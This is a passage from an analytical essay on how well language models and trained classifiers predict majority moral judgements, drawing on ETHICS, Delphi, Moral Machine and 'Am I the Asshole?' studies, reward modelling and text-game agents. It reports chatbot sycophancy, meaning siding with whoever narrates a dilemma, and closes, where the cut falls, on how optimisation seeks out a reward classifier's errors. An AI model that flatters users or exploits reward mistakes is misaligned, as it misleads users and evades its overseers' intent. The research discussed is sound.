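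A country that disagrees with the global majority on one dilemma will often disagree on similar ones. If country A is more accepting of sacrifices in general, a model trained on population-weighted labels will err in the same direction there on a whole class of cases. Collecting more votes, from country A or elsewhere, would not help. A user in country A couldn't detect the problem from the model's accuracy on held-out test items, since those items have the same global labels.

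Majorities in different countries may rarely disagree about clear cases. On the short ETHICS cases, which had passed an agreement filter, the majority verdict among Indian workers contradicted only about 6% of the labels.

### Do language models track the differences?

A language model could predict a separate verdict for each country instead of a single label. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether models answer differently in different languages and how well their answers fit the Moral Machine's national results. They wrote 460 driverless-car dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models.

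For each language, they recorded how often the model spared humans over pets, more people over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of higher over lower status. They then compared these six shares, $p_{m}$, with the human ones, $p_{h}$:

$$\text{misalignment} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left(p_{h,i}-p_{m,i}\right)^2}$$

The score runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to about 2.45. A score of 0.6 corresponds to an error of roughly 24 percentage points on each of the six preferences, and only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below that. Jin and colleagues conclude that most models don't align well with human preferences.

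But this score measures how closely a model matches the strength of people's preferences, not whether it picks the option most people prefer. If people in a country chose the more popular side 75% of the time on all six preferences, a model that always chose that side would get every majority right, yet its misalignment would be 0.61, worse than the three best models. GPT-4o mini had the worst score, largely because it tended to give the same answer every time. For instance, it always saved humans over pets, which is also what most people prefer. Conversely, if a model spared women 48% of the time in a country where people did so 52% of the time, being on the wrong side would barely affect its score.

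The models' answers varied with the language. Llama 3.1 70B's answers gave more weight to animals' lives in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages. Across the five most widely spoken languages, its misalignment ranged from 0.38 in Chinese to 0.68 in Spanish. For most models, misalignment had no significant relation to how many people speak the language.

A model that gave identical answers in every language, and so tracked no national differences, could still score about equally well everywhere if people's preferences are broadly similar. Some of the variation may come from translation or phrasing. Jin and colleagues reworded each dilemma five ways for two Llama models in 14 languages, and in about a quarter of cases fewer than four of the five versions got the same answer. Language is also a rough stand-in for country. Spain belongs to the Western cluster and Mexico to the Southern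 one, so no single set of answers in Spanish can fit both.

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, studied the harder task of predicting what a particular person would do. Their dataset, UniMoral, contains dilemmas from psychology and Reddit in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three people per language chose between two actions in each dilemma and filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values. Kumar and Jurgens then tested whether three small language models could predict each person's choice from their values, self-description or earlier choices. Predictions were most accurate when the models were given information about the person's moral values, but even these were not significantly better than chance.

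UniMoral isn't suited to comparing national majorities, because three people are too few. If 60% of each language's speakers favour the same action, a panel of three has a 35% chance of getting the wrong majority, and panels from two languages will disagree about 46% of the time. Anyone who counted these disagreements would find many moral differences between languages that don't exist. Models' failure to predict individuals also doesn't settle whether they can predict majorities, because majorities are often easier to predict.

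The best human data for this purpose come from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys nationally representative samples of at least 1,000 adults per country. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to predict each country's average answer to 36 questions with fixed response options from the programme's survey on family values and gender roles in 32 countries. The combined survey results came out in August 2025, after both models' training data ended.

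| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with national averages | .60 | .50 |
| Mean squared error | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Among the best-predicted countries | United States, Italy, Hungary | India, South Africa, United States |
| Among the worst-predicted countries | Japan, Greece, France | Japan, Slovenia, Finland |

The correlation of .60 pools all the questions and all the countries, so it doesn't by itself show how well the model tells countries apart. Some statements are popular nearly everywhere and others nearly nowhere, and a model that predicted this pattern would achieve a positive correlation even if it gave every country the same prediction. GPT-4.1's correlation with the averages of all countries combined was .68, so its predictions clearly reflected some of the differences between questions. To show that they also reflected differences between countries, researchers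 would have to check whether the model ranks the countries correctly on each question.

GPT-4.1's typical error, the square root of 0.43, is about two-thirds of a point on the response scale. An error that size could easily put a country on the wrong side of a close question. GPT-4.1's mean squared error was 0.25 to 0.31 in its five best countries and 0.59 to 0.84 in its five worst. Both models did well in the United States and badly in Japan and France, but in many other countries one did well where the other didn't, so a model's reliability in a country doesn't show that another model will be reliable there. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

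Dillion and colleagues also had Llama answer the 36 questions in place of 16,000 actual respondents, 500 from each country. They gave it each person's country, age, sex, education, employment and religion, and whether the person lived in a town. Llama's answers correlated with the real ones at only .28. Its predictions for individuals in India and South Africa were among its least accurate, even though its predictions of those countries' averages were among its most accurate.

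The researchers came closer to a country's real distribution of answers by asking the model what percentage of people there would choose each option than by simulating citizens one by one. Combining those percentages with the model's estimates of the average and the spread also worked better than simulation. The percentages also give an estimate of how close the vote would be, which a single predicted answer does not.

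## Can models predict the majority verdict on dilemmas nobody has labelled?

Nobody can poll people about every situation. Large moral surveys are appealing partly because a model might learn from the votes to predict verdicts on dilemmas the surveys left out. Researchers first trained models directly on survey labels. More recently, they have asked general-purpose chatbots what people would think.

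### Models trained on the labels

Hendrycks and colleagues trained several language models on ETHICS and tested them on two sets of unseen cases: an ordinary held-out sample and a harder set, filtered to favour items models tend to get wrong. On everyday morality, the best of the trained models, RoBERTa-large, correctly labelled 90.4% of the ordinary cases but only 63.4% of the harder ones, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-3, a much larger model that saw only a few examples in its prompt, scored 73.3% on the ordinary cases and 66.0% on the harder ones.

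RoBERTa lost its lead on the harder set, so it had probably learned some of the ETHICS writers' habits along with their moral judgments. But the comparison may overstate how well GPT-3 does against RoBERTa if the filter for the harder set selected cases that are hard for smaller models in particular. Both sets contain only cases that passed the agreement filter, so neither score covers cases that divide people.

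Delphi, the model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, did better on its own held-out items. Jiang and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge whether each of Delphi's answers to 1,000 open questions and 1,000 yes-or-no questions was plausible. A majority of the three accepted 91.2% of the answers to open questions and 94.3% of the answers to yes-or-no questions, which average to the well-known figure of 92.8%. This test is slightly easier than predicting a vote, because people may accept an answer they would not have given themselves.

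Delphi also did well against the original labels:

| Held-out items | Delphi | Always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions: good, neutral or bad | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Open questions: bad or not bad | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 98.0% | 50.0% |

The yes-or-no items are rules of thumb and their negations, so a model can get them right by detecting that "wrong" doesn't fit turning down a trip. Delphi got about one item in five wrong in the first row, which is the most demanding. Many of those errors must have been between good and neutral, because merging the two raises the score by 13 points.

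*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, reports that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 items. Training on all 1.39 million raised accuracy to 93.2%, which nearly halved the error rate. So most of Delphi's success came from what the underlying model had already learned from general text and common-sense exercises. The high accuracy after so little training also suggests that the held-out items were much like one another, since 1,400 examples could hardly have covered a very varied collection.

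The mix of examples mattered too. Delphi scored 87.1% when trained only on simple actions, such as "speaking", and 89.7% when trained on a mixture a seventh of the size that included combinations, such as "speaking loudly in a library". Judgements on combinations are therefore worth collecting if a model needs to handle new combinations of familiar features.

To test Delphi outside the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts. For example, they expanded ignoring a phone call into ignoring a friend's call during working hours, or ignoring a call from parents who had abandoned you. Delphi judged 88.7% of the situations correctly, compared with 75.4% for the better of two GPT-3 versions. When added context made people's judgements harsher or milder, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the right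 amount.

A model can correctly predict whether each detail makes an act more or less acceptable to people and still get some verdicts wrong. After a detail that makes the act more acceptable to both, people may approve of it while the model still condemns it. The researchers also chose the 259 situations themselves, so the test covers only the kinds of context that occurred to them.

Delphi's online demonstration received more than four million queries from the public. On unusual ones, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", Delphi sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system that combined Delphi's answers with explicit rules against killing, deceiving and other harms. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public but 2.0% less accurate on held-out items from the Norm Bank, so testing only on the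 held-out items would have missed the improvement.

### What would a fair sample of situations be?

Soon after Delphi's release, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a model like it can be good only if its training situations represent the situations that call for moral judgement. They don't see how anyone could work out what properties such a sample should have, or show that the Norm Bank has them. In an election poll, the sample represents a known population, such as everyone on the electoral roll, but there is no such list of moral situations.

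It is even unclear which questions count as moral. When asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad", which Talat and colleagues regard as health advice, not a moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection because, according to recent work in moral psychology, no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. That argument supports including questions about conventions, such as wearing pyjamas to a party, better than it supports including questions about allergies.

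In the journal version of their work, Jiang and colleagues answer Talat and colleagues by citing research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy on moral similarities between societies. They conclude that there is enough widespread agreement for machines to learn from. This responds to the worry that people disagree too much, but it only partly addresses the sampling problem. If people agreed about nearly everything, the researchers' choice of situations would matter less, but the evidence for widespread agreement also comes from selected situations.

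A more modest and manageable goal is to estimate a model's error rate on the questions its users actually ask. A developer can draw some of those questions at random and put them to a panel of people, which gives an unbiased estimate for one system over one period. Jiang and colleagues came close when they had workers correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the demonstration, but they had searched for queries about gender, race and other identities to reduce bias, so the collection isn't a random sample. The error rate would also go out of date as users changed their questions, and it wouldn't cover the situations that a system acting on its own encounters without anyone typing them in.

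Talat and colleagues add that even an excellent model could only mimic the people whose judgements went into it. That is a serious limit for anyone who wants a moral authority, but mimicry is the aim when predicting a majority verdict. It is still unclear how far that mimicry extends beyond the cases in the data.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In 2023, Dillion and others found that GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model used without any moral training set, gave 464 short scenarios ratings that correlated at .95 with people's average ratings. This result may not hold for new dilemmas, because the scenarios came from published psychology papers and the model's training data might have included them or something very similar.

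In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) edited 30 of these scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words the same. They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both. The table shows some of the average ratings.

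| Original → edited version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Paying off debts before buying *things for oneself* → *food for one's children* | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
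| Closing the lift before an elderly *neighbour* → *mosquito* could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Rescuing *a kitten from a tree* → *a tree from a kitten* (injured in both) | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

Across all 30 pairs, people's averages moved by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, but this training made hardly any difference here.

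Every model's ratings correlated with people's at .97 or better on the original versions. The correlations ranged from .46 to .64 on the edited versions. Simply reusing people's ratings of the originals would have given a correlation of .54, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's .53.

Schröder and colleagues attribute this to how language models learn. They argue that a model trained on text can be expected to treat similar strings of words alike, but is not guaranteed to treat similar meanings alike. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this explanation well. Llama's fit it less well, because its ratings moved about half as far as people's, and the ratings of a model that responded only to surface wording would have moved less. Llama's and Centaur's ratings still followed a significantly different pattern from people's.

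In the published averages, GPT-4o-mini's ratings were on the same side of neutral as people's for all 30 originals. For the edited versions, they were on the opposite side eight times, and in one other case people's average was exactly zero. In four of those eight, people's average was within half a point of neutral. The other four were the prisoners, the rats, the mosquito and a runner who ran on the course during a marathon to win.

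An average is only a rough guide to the majority verdict. If 60% of people rate an act at +1 and the other 40% rate it at −4, the average is −1 even though most people approve. Still, the average of −1.35 for freeing rightfully convicted prisoners is more than five points below GPT-4o-mini's 3.81.

### Seventy-two new scenarios

Dillion and colleagues replied that many of the edited scenarios hardly made sense. If people don't know what it means to rescue a tree from a kitten, their average rating isn't a meaningful target, and a model's failure to predict it doesn't necessarily show that the model gets morality wrong.

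The study created 72 new scenarios by rewording 72 existing ones. The rewording changed features known to affect moral judgement: how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the victim was, and whether the person acted intentionally. A sample of 727 Americans, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, rated both sets, as did four language models.

| | Old scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
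| Correlation with people's averages | .97 to .98 | .89 to .95 |
| Mean squared error | 0.53 to 1.56 | 0.61 to 2.29 |

Each cell shows the range across the four models. Their errors were on average 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new scenarios were unlikely to be in any model's training data, so memory can't explain the results on them, though it might explain the results on the old scenarios.

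Dillion and colleagues also had people rate how confusing the scenarios were. Schröder and colleagues' edited versions averaged 2.70, compared with 1.58 for the 72 new scenarios, and people disagreed more about the edited versions. To see whether this explained the models' poor performance, Dillion and colleagues estimated how much larger the models' errors were on the edited versions than on their originals.

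| What the analysis holds constant | Extra error on Schröder and colleagues' edits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 points | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| Confusion | 0.63 points | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| Confusion and disagreement | 0.44 points | −0.21 to 1.08 |

The last estimate isn't significantly different from zero, and Dillion and colleagues conclude that confusing items probably explain much of the earlier failure. That seems right, but the estimate's interval extends up to 1.08, the size of the original gap, so 30 pairs are too few to show that the gap has gone.

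Holding disagreement constant is also questionable here. People may disagree about a scenario because they can't make sense of it, or because they understand it but have different values. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the two, and that the models may do worse on contested items. If they do, holding disagreement constant removes the part of the gap that matters for predicting majority verdicts on contested dilemmas.

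A shortage of raters can't explain the largest misses either. About 187 people rated each version in Schröder and colleagues' experiment, so each average has a standard error of 0.1 to 0.2 points. GPT-4o-mini missed the average for the prisoners by more than five points. That scenario also makes sense, although a hurried reader could misread "rightfully" as "wrongfully".

The two experiments test different abilities. Schröder and colleagues kept nearly all the words, so a model could do well only by noticing what the small change meant. Their experiment is good evidence that some models missed such changes, but the items were odd, so it is hard to say how often this would happen with ordinary questions. Dillion and colleagues show that models rank new, sensible scenarios much as Americans do. A high correlation across 72 scenarios doesn't require a model to react correctly to one-word changes,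 because each scenario usually contains plenty of other clues.

A test that combined the two experiments would keep the small edits, discard those that people find confusing, and report whether the model's verdict matches the majority's for each remaining scenario. It would also need current models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the newest model in either experiment is a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the 0.42-point shift is better evidence of how a model can fail than of how often current models do.

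### How a high correlation can hide wrong majorities

Both sides of this dispute rely heavily on correlations, which are a poor way to find out whether a model gets close cases right. Suppose people rate 100 dilemmas from −4 to +4. On 90 of them the average is clear, at +3 for half and −3 for the other half. The remaining ten are close, with five at +0.5 and five at −0.5. Three imaginary models all match people exactly on the 90 clear dilemmas and differ only on the ten close ones:

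| Model's rating of the close dilemmas | Wrong side | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points from neutral, on the wrong side | 10 of 10 | .99 |
| 3 points from neutral, on the wrong side | 10 of 10 | .93 |
| 3 points from neutral, on the right side | 0 of 10 | .96 |

The first model is wrong about every close dilemma but has a higher correlation than the third, which gets them all right. This is because the clear dilemmas are so far from neutral that they almost entirely determine the correlation. The second model is wrong by a wide margin about all ten close dilemmas, yet its correlation is still within the range that Dillion and colleagues found for their new scenarios.

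Schröder and colleagues' 30 original items are an extreme example, because people's average ratings were all at least 1.96 points from neutral, with 16 on the ethical side and 14 on the unethical side. A rule that gave every ethical act one score and every unethical act another would have correlated with those averages at .99, matching the best of the four models. A model could therefore reach .99 just by telling ethical acts from unethical ones in cases where hardly anybody would hesitate.

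The size of the errors is more informative. On Dillion and colleagues' new scenarios, the root-mean-square errors range from about 0.8 to 1.5 points. If errors follow a normal distribution with a typical size of 1 point, the model would predict the wrong side of neutral about once in 700 cases when people's average is 3 points from neutral. When the average is 0.5 points from neutral, it would be wrong 31% of the time.

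### Contested cases

Researchers have to sort dilemmas by consensus level to learn whether models fail on close cases. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, dividing 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" into five nearly equal bands, from those that split the forum almost evenly to those on which at least 90% agreed. Ten language models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, with randomness turned up so that their answers could vary. The researchers then measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

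The models' answers were close to people's when people agreed. The gap between them grew as consensus fell, reaching about 0.34 for OpenAI's models on the most evenly split dilemmas. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the gap only to about 0.3. Even the best models often gave the same answer almost every time to a dilemma that split people evenly.

Like Jin and colleagues' misalignment score, this gap measures how well the models match the split in opinion, not whether they choose the majority's side. The next table shows the gap for three imaginary models.

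| Consensus level | Always gives the majority's answer | Always gives the minority's answer | Gives each answer half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

A model that predicted every majority correctly would show the same pattern that Russo and colleagues found, with small gaps on clear dilemmas and large ones on contested dilemmas. Its average gap over five equal bands would be 0.25, the same average they report for OpenAI's models. The real models weren't perfect majority predictors, since their gap on the closest dilemmas was 0.34 rather than the 0.45 a perfect predictor would have. But we can't tell from this measure how often they sided with the minority.

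A second set of results, with randomness set to zero, allows a rough estimate of how often each model chose the majority's side. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its average gap would be about 0.25 if it always chose the majority's side and 0.75 if it never did. The gap was 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the five bands, GPT-4o-mini chose the majority's side about 82% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68%. Both figures would be lower if the mistakes were concentrated in the close dilemmas, as seems likely, because a mistake on a close dilemma adds little to the gap.

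The models also failed on some cases where commenters nearly all agreed. When the models read the original posts, in which people tell their own side of the story, their answers were close to the forum's if more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator. If more than 90% condemned the narrator, the difference was about three times as large. Russo and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to side with the person they are talking to. When they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts in a neutral style, the asymmetry nearly disappeared.

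Whether a model predicts the majority can therefore depend on who narrates the dilemma. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually tell their own side, so the original posts are the more realistic test. Another limitation is that the main results compare votes on the original posts with model answers to the rewritten versions. In a check with 100 people, readers of the two versions gave matching answers to 86–92% of questions about the main facts, so a few dilemmas may have changed in the rewriting.

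Russo and colleagues then tried to bring the models' answers closer to the forum's. They used commenters' reasons to estimate how often people mention each of 60 values, such as autonomy or honesty, when they discuss a given topic. For each simulated respondent, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge by those values. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8. On 300 new dilemmas that were not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 to 11.

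A model that gave each answer half the time would also do well on the closest dilemmas but badly on the clear ones, so an average gap of 8 or 11 points means that the method tracks the consensus level. If a predicted vote share is usually within 11 points of the true one, it will match the majority verdict on most dilemmas with a consensus level well above 60%. However, the method needs a large supply of human reasoning about the topic, which is missing for new kinds of dilemmas.

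### Do different models and prompts give the same verdict?

A prediction of the majority verdict should not depend on which model makes it. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 models and measured how far each model's preferences were from people's. Commercial models and open models with more than ten billion parameters were relatively close, and larger open models were closer than smaller ones. But newer versions of a model weren't consistently closer than older ones, and many models put too much weight on particular principles.

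A model can share every human preference and still reach the opposite verdict if it gives one principle too much weight, as with the two imaginary countries that both favoured children and larger groups. For example, a model that gives more weight to group size than people do could save two elderly people where most people would save one child.

Everyday quarrels produced more disagreement. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had seven models assign blame in more than 10,000 dilemmas from the forum "Am I the Asshole?". The models' verdicts differed substantially from the forum's. Each model was fairly consistent when asked again, but the models often disagreed with one another.

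Disagreement between models limits how accurate they can be. When two models give different verdicts on the same dilemma, at least one of them is wrong about the majority. If they differ on a share d of the dilemmas, their average accuracy can't be higher than 1 − d/2. For example, two models that differ on 30% of dilemmas have an average accuracy of at most 85%. A researcher can calculate this limit without surveying anyone. Agreement is much weaker evidence about accuracy, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

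The same model can also change its answer when the prompt changes in a way no human voter would care about. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can be enough. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements, including claims that those judgements match people's, do not hold. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that testing the 72 new scenarios doesn't address this objection, because the test changed the meaning of the scenarios but not the format of the question.

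Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each question in several formats, with the options in both orders, and combining the answers. A prediction deserves more trust if the model picks the same side in nine formats out of ten than if it does so in only six.

Another approach is to learn explicitly which circumstances change people's judgments. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a system called COMETH, which starts from 300 scenarios about six kinds of act that involve killing, deceiving or breaking the law. For each scenario, 101 participants could blame the person, support them or stay neutral. The system groups scenarios about the same act by how participants' answers were distributed. A language model then describes the circumstances as a list of yes-or-no features, and the system learns how much weight to give each feature.

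COMETH matched the majority about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that the researchers asked directly. Guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%, so those models are a very weak baseline. An error rate of about 40% is also disappointing for a system built around the same participants' judgements, though the researchers chose ambiguous acts on purpose. Its advantage is that people can inspect it. If the system excuses a lie because the liar was protecting somebody, researchers can see the weight it gives that feature and ask a new panel whether it's right.

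### Can a model flag the cases it will get wrong?

Errors on close dilemmas would do less harm if the model could identify those dilemmas in advance, so that someone could ask real people about them. Dillion and colleagues tested several possible warning signs on the moral scenarios. The table gives the correlations for two of their models.

| The model's estimate | What it should predict | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
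|---|---|---|---|
| How confusing people will find the scenario | People's confusion ratings | .46 | .81 |
| How widely people's ratings will spread | The actual spread | .35 | .53 |
| Its confidence in its own rating | The size of its error (should be negative) | .20 | −.02 |

GPT-5 was good at spotting confusing scenarios and moderately good at predicting disagreement. Its confidence in its own rating did not predict how far that rating was from people's average. GPT-4o-mini tended to make larger errors when it was more confident.

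A developer should therefore ask a model how people will answer and pay little attention to how sure it is of its own answer. It is better to ask for the percentage of people choosing each rating, as with the family-values survey, and add up the percentages on each side of neutral. The spread of ratings is a less reliable guide to the majority, because it can be wide when nearly everyone approves and narrow when ratings cluster around neutral and there is hardly any majority.

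Asking GPT-5 for percentages was among the most accurate ways to recover the full range of people's answers. It was also one of the few tasks on which GPT-5's more confident answers were more accurate. The method worked poorly for Qwen3-32B, even though that model's average ratings were closer to people's than GPT-5's were. Qwen3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and those were poor. Predicting what people think on average and predicting how they will divide seem to be partly separate abilities, and a majority verdict on a close dilemma depends on the second.

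## How are these verdicts used as training rewards, and what does optimisation do to their errors?

A wrong prediction of the majority verdict does little harm if it only lowers a test score. It does more harm when developers use the predictions to train another AI system, because that system changes its behaviour to score well. In this process, called reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the system's outputs or actions, and the system becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

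### From pairs of options to one score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. People see two options, such as two replies to the same question, and pick the better one. The model gives each option a single number, u. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into the probability that a person picks a over b:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula closely resembles the Thurstone–Mosteller model in Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, but its curve is slightly different.

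For each comparison, the model's penalty is −log P, where P is the probability it gave the option the person picked. If it gave that option 88%, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it gave it 12%, the penalty is about 2.1. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total penalty. Afterwards, the model can score any text, including options nobody has compared.

One part of ETHICS already has this form. Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to write two scenarios and say which was more pleasant for the person in it, from the perspective of a typical American. For example, biting into a sour apple ranks above biting into a laundry detergent pod. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers dropped those that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs. A model trained on these pairs gives each scenario one number and is tested on whether the numbers put each pair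 in the right order.

A developer could use that number as a reward without changing the model. But it measures how pleasant a situation is for one person, so a theft could score highly if the thief enjoyed it. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that ETHICS is big enough to test a model's understanding of ethics but too small to teach it reliably.

### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula describes people who value the options alike and whose choices differ only by chance. When people really disagree, a model with one score per option has to combine their views, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how it does this in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

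Let p(a,c) be the share of people who choose a over c, and suppose the comparisons cover every pair equally often. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{a \neq c} p(a,c)\,\log \sigma\big(u(a)-u(c)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to u(a) to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) = \sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(u(a)-u(c)\big)$$

The left side adds up option a's actual vote shares against all the other options, and the right side adds up the shares the model predicts. If we add ½ to both sides, to count a against itself, the right side becomes the same increasing function of u(a) for every option. So an option with a larger total vote share always gets a higher score. Ranking options by this total is equivalent to the Borda count, which awards points by rank.

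The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose a colleague has hidden a serious mistake, and 60% of people rank reporting it first, talking to the colleague second and saying nothing third. The other 40% rank talking first, saying nothing second and reporting third.

| | Share against reporting | Share against talking | Share against saying nothing | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
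| Report the mistake | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Talk to the colleague | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Say nothing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.2 |

A system trained on these scores would talk to the colleague, although 60% of people think reporting is best. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people would choose talking over reporting, when only 40% do. The outcome depends on which options the survey included. If the researchers had left out the option of saying nothing, which is nobody's first choice, reporting would have won.

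Talking may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it isn't the majority verdict. This problem arises when a system chooses among many possible replies or actions, as chatbots and agents do. It can't arise with only two options, because the Borda count and the majority then agree. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every option its own score, so a real reward model will follow the Borda count only approximately.

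Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. The reward model scores this information low, although it makes a great difference to the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always tell from such choices alone which option has the greater average benefit. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the chatbot to help people, rather than only match the majority verdict.

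### Moral judgements in text adventures

The best-documented attempts to steer an agent with lay judgements involve games. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company, in which the player types commands such as "open door". A team of students spent six months marking every harmful or helpful act in the source code. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

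The researchers' agent chooses among commands suggested by a language model and normally picks the one with the highest estimated future score. The researchers added a classifier trained on the everyday-morality cases in ETHICS, which receives each command as a short sentence beginning with "I". If the classifier rates the act as immoral enough, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's estimated value, which effectively rules the command out.

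This is a filter on actions, not a reward. The researchers also tried a reward version, which subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward after each act the classifier labelled immoral. For comparison, they ran both versions with the students' annotations in place of the classifier. The immorality score in the table is the total severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others in one game, with each act rated from 1 to 3.

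| What steers the agent | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the game's points | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, as a penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, as a filter | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Annotations, as a penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Annotations, as a filter | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The filter reduced immorality by 39% according to the paper's tables, though its text gives 64%. Perfect judgements would have removed nearly all of the rest, so most of the remaining immorality score of 1.90 comes from the classifier's mistakes. The classifier got only 63.4% of the harder ETHICS cases right. It also reads the command without the scene, so it can't tell, for example, whether a lamp the agent takes belongs to somebody.

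The researchers started the agents at five points in each game, from the beginning to 80% of the way through, but the agents earned on average less than 4% of the points still available. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an average immorality of 14.12, so the agents probably never faced many of the moral choices that finishing a game involves. These results don't show how well the classifier would have handled those choices.

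Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used Delphi in the same games, but at an earlier stage. Because Delphi was too large to run at every step, they used it to rate a collection of commands from other games, and then trained a small language model to suggest commands, giving less weight to the ones Delphi had rated as bad. The agent learned to play using this model's suggestions, with only the game's points as its reward.

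By a slightly different measure of harm, this agent scored 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the agent with the ETHICS filter, and it completed 3.76% of the games instead of 3.39%. That is 15% less harm, or 25% less for each percentage point of the game completed. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues also added a penalty to the agent's reward, based on a smaller relative of Delphi, harm rose to 1.53 and completion fell to 2.45%. With the same small model as a filter, harm was 1.33 and completion was 3.54%. They think that an agent has trouble learning to pursue two goals at once, and that the penalty adds noise to its training.

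In both projects, moral judgements worked less well as a reward than in some other role. But neither project measured agreement with a majority of ordinary people. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed 210 of the annotated moments to crowdworkers, who agreed with the students on whether an act was good or bad only 67% of the time.

### Why a searching system finds the mistakes

A held-out test measures a model's accuracy on cases that somebody else chose. When the model's scores are used as training rewards, the cases come from the outputs of the system being trained, and optimisation favours high-scoring outputs whether or not the scores are correct.

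Suppose a moral classifier is wrong about 7.2% of actions, which was Delphi's error rate on its held-out test, and that its mistakes are independent. If a system considers 20 possible actions, the chance that the classifier misjudges at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.928^{20} \approx 78\%$$

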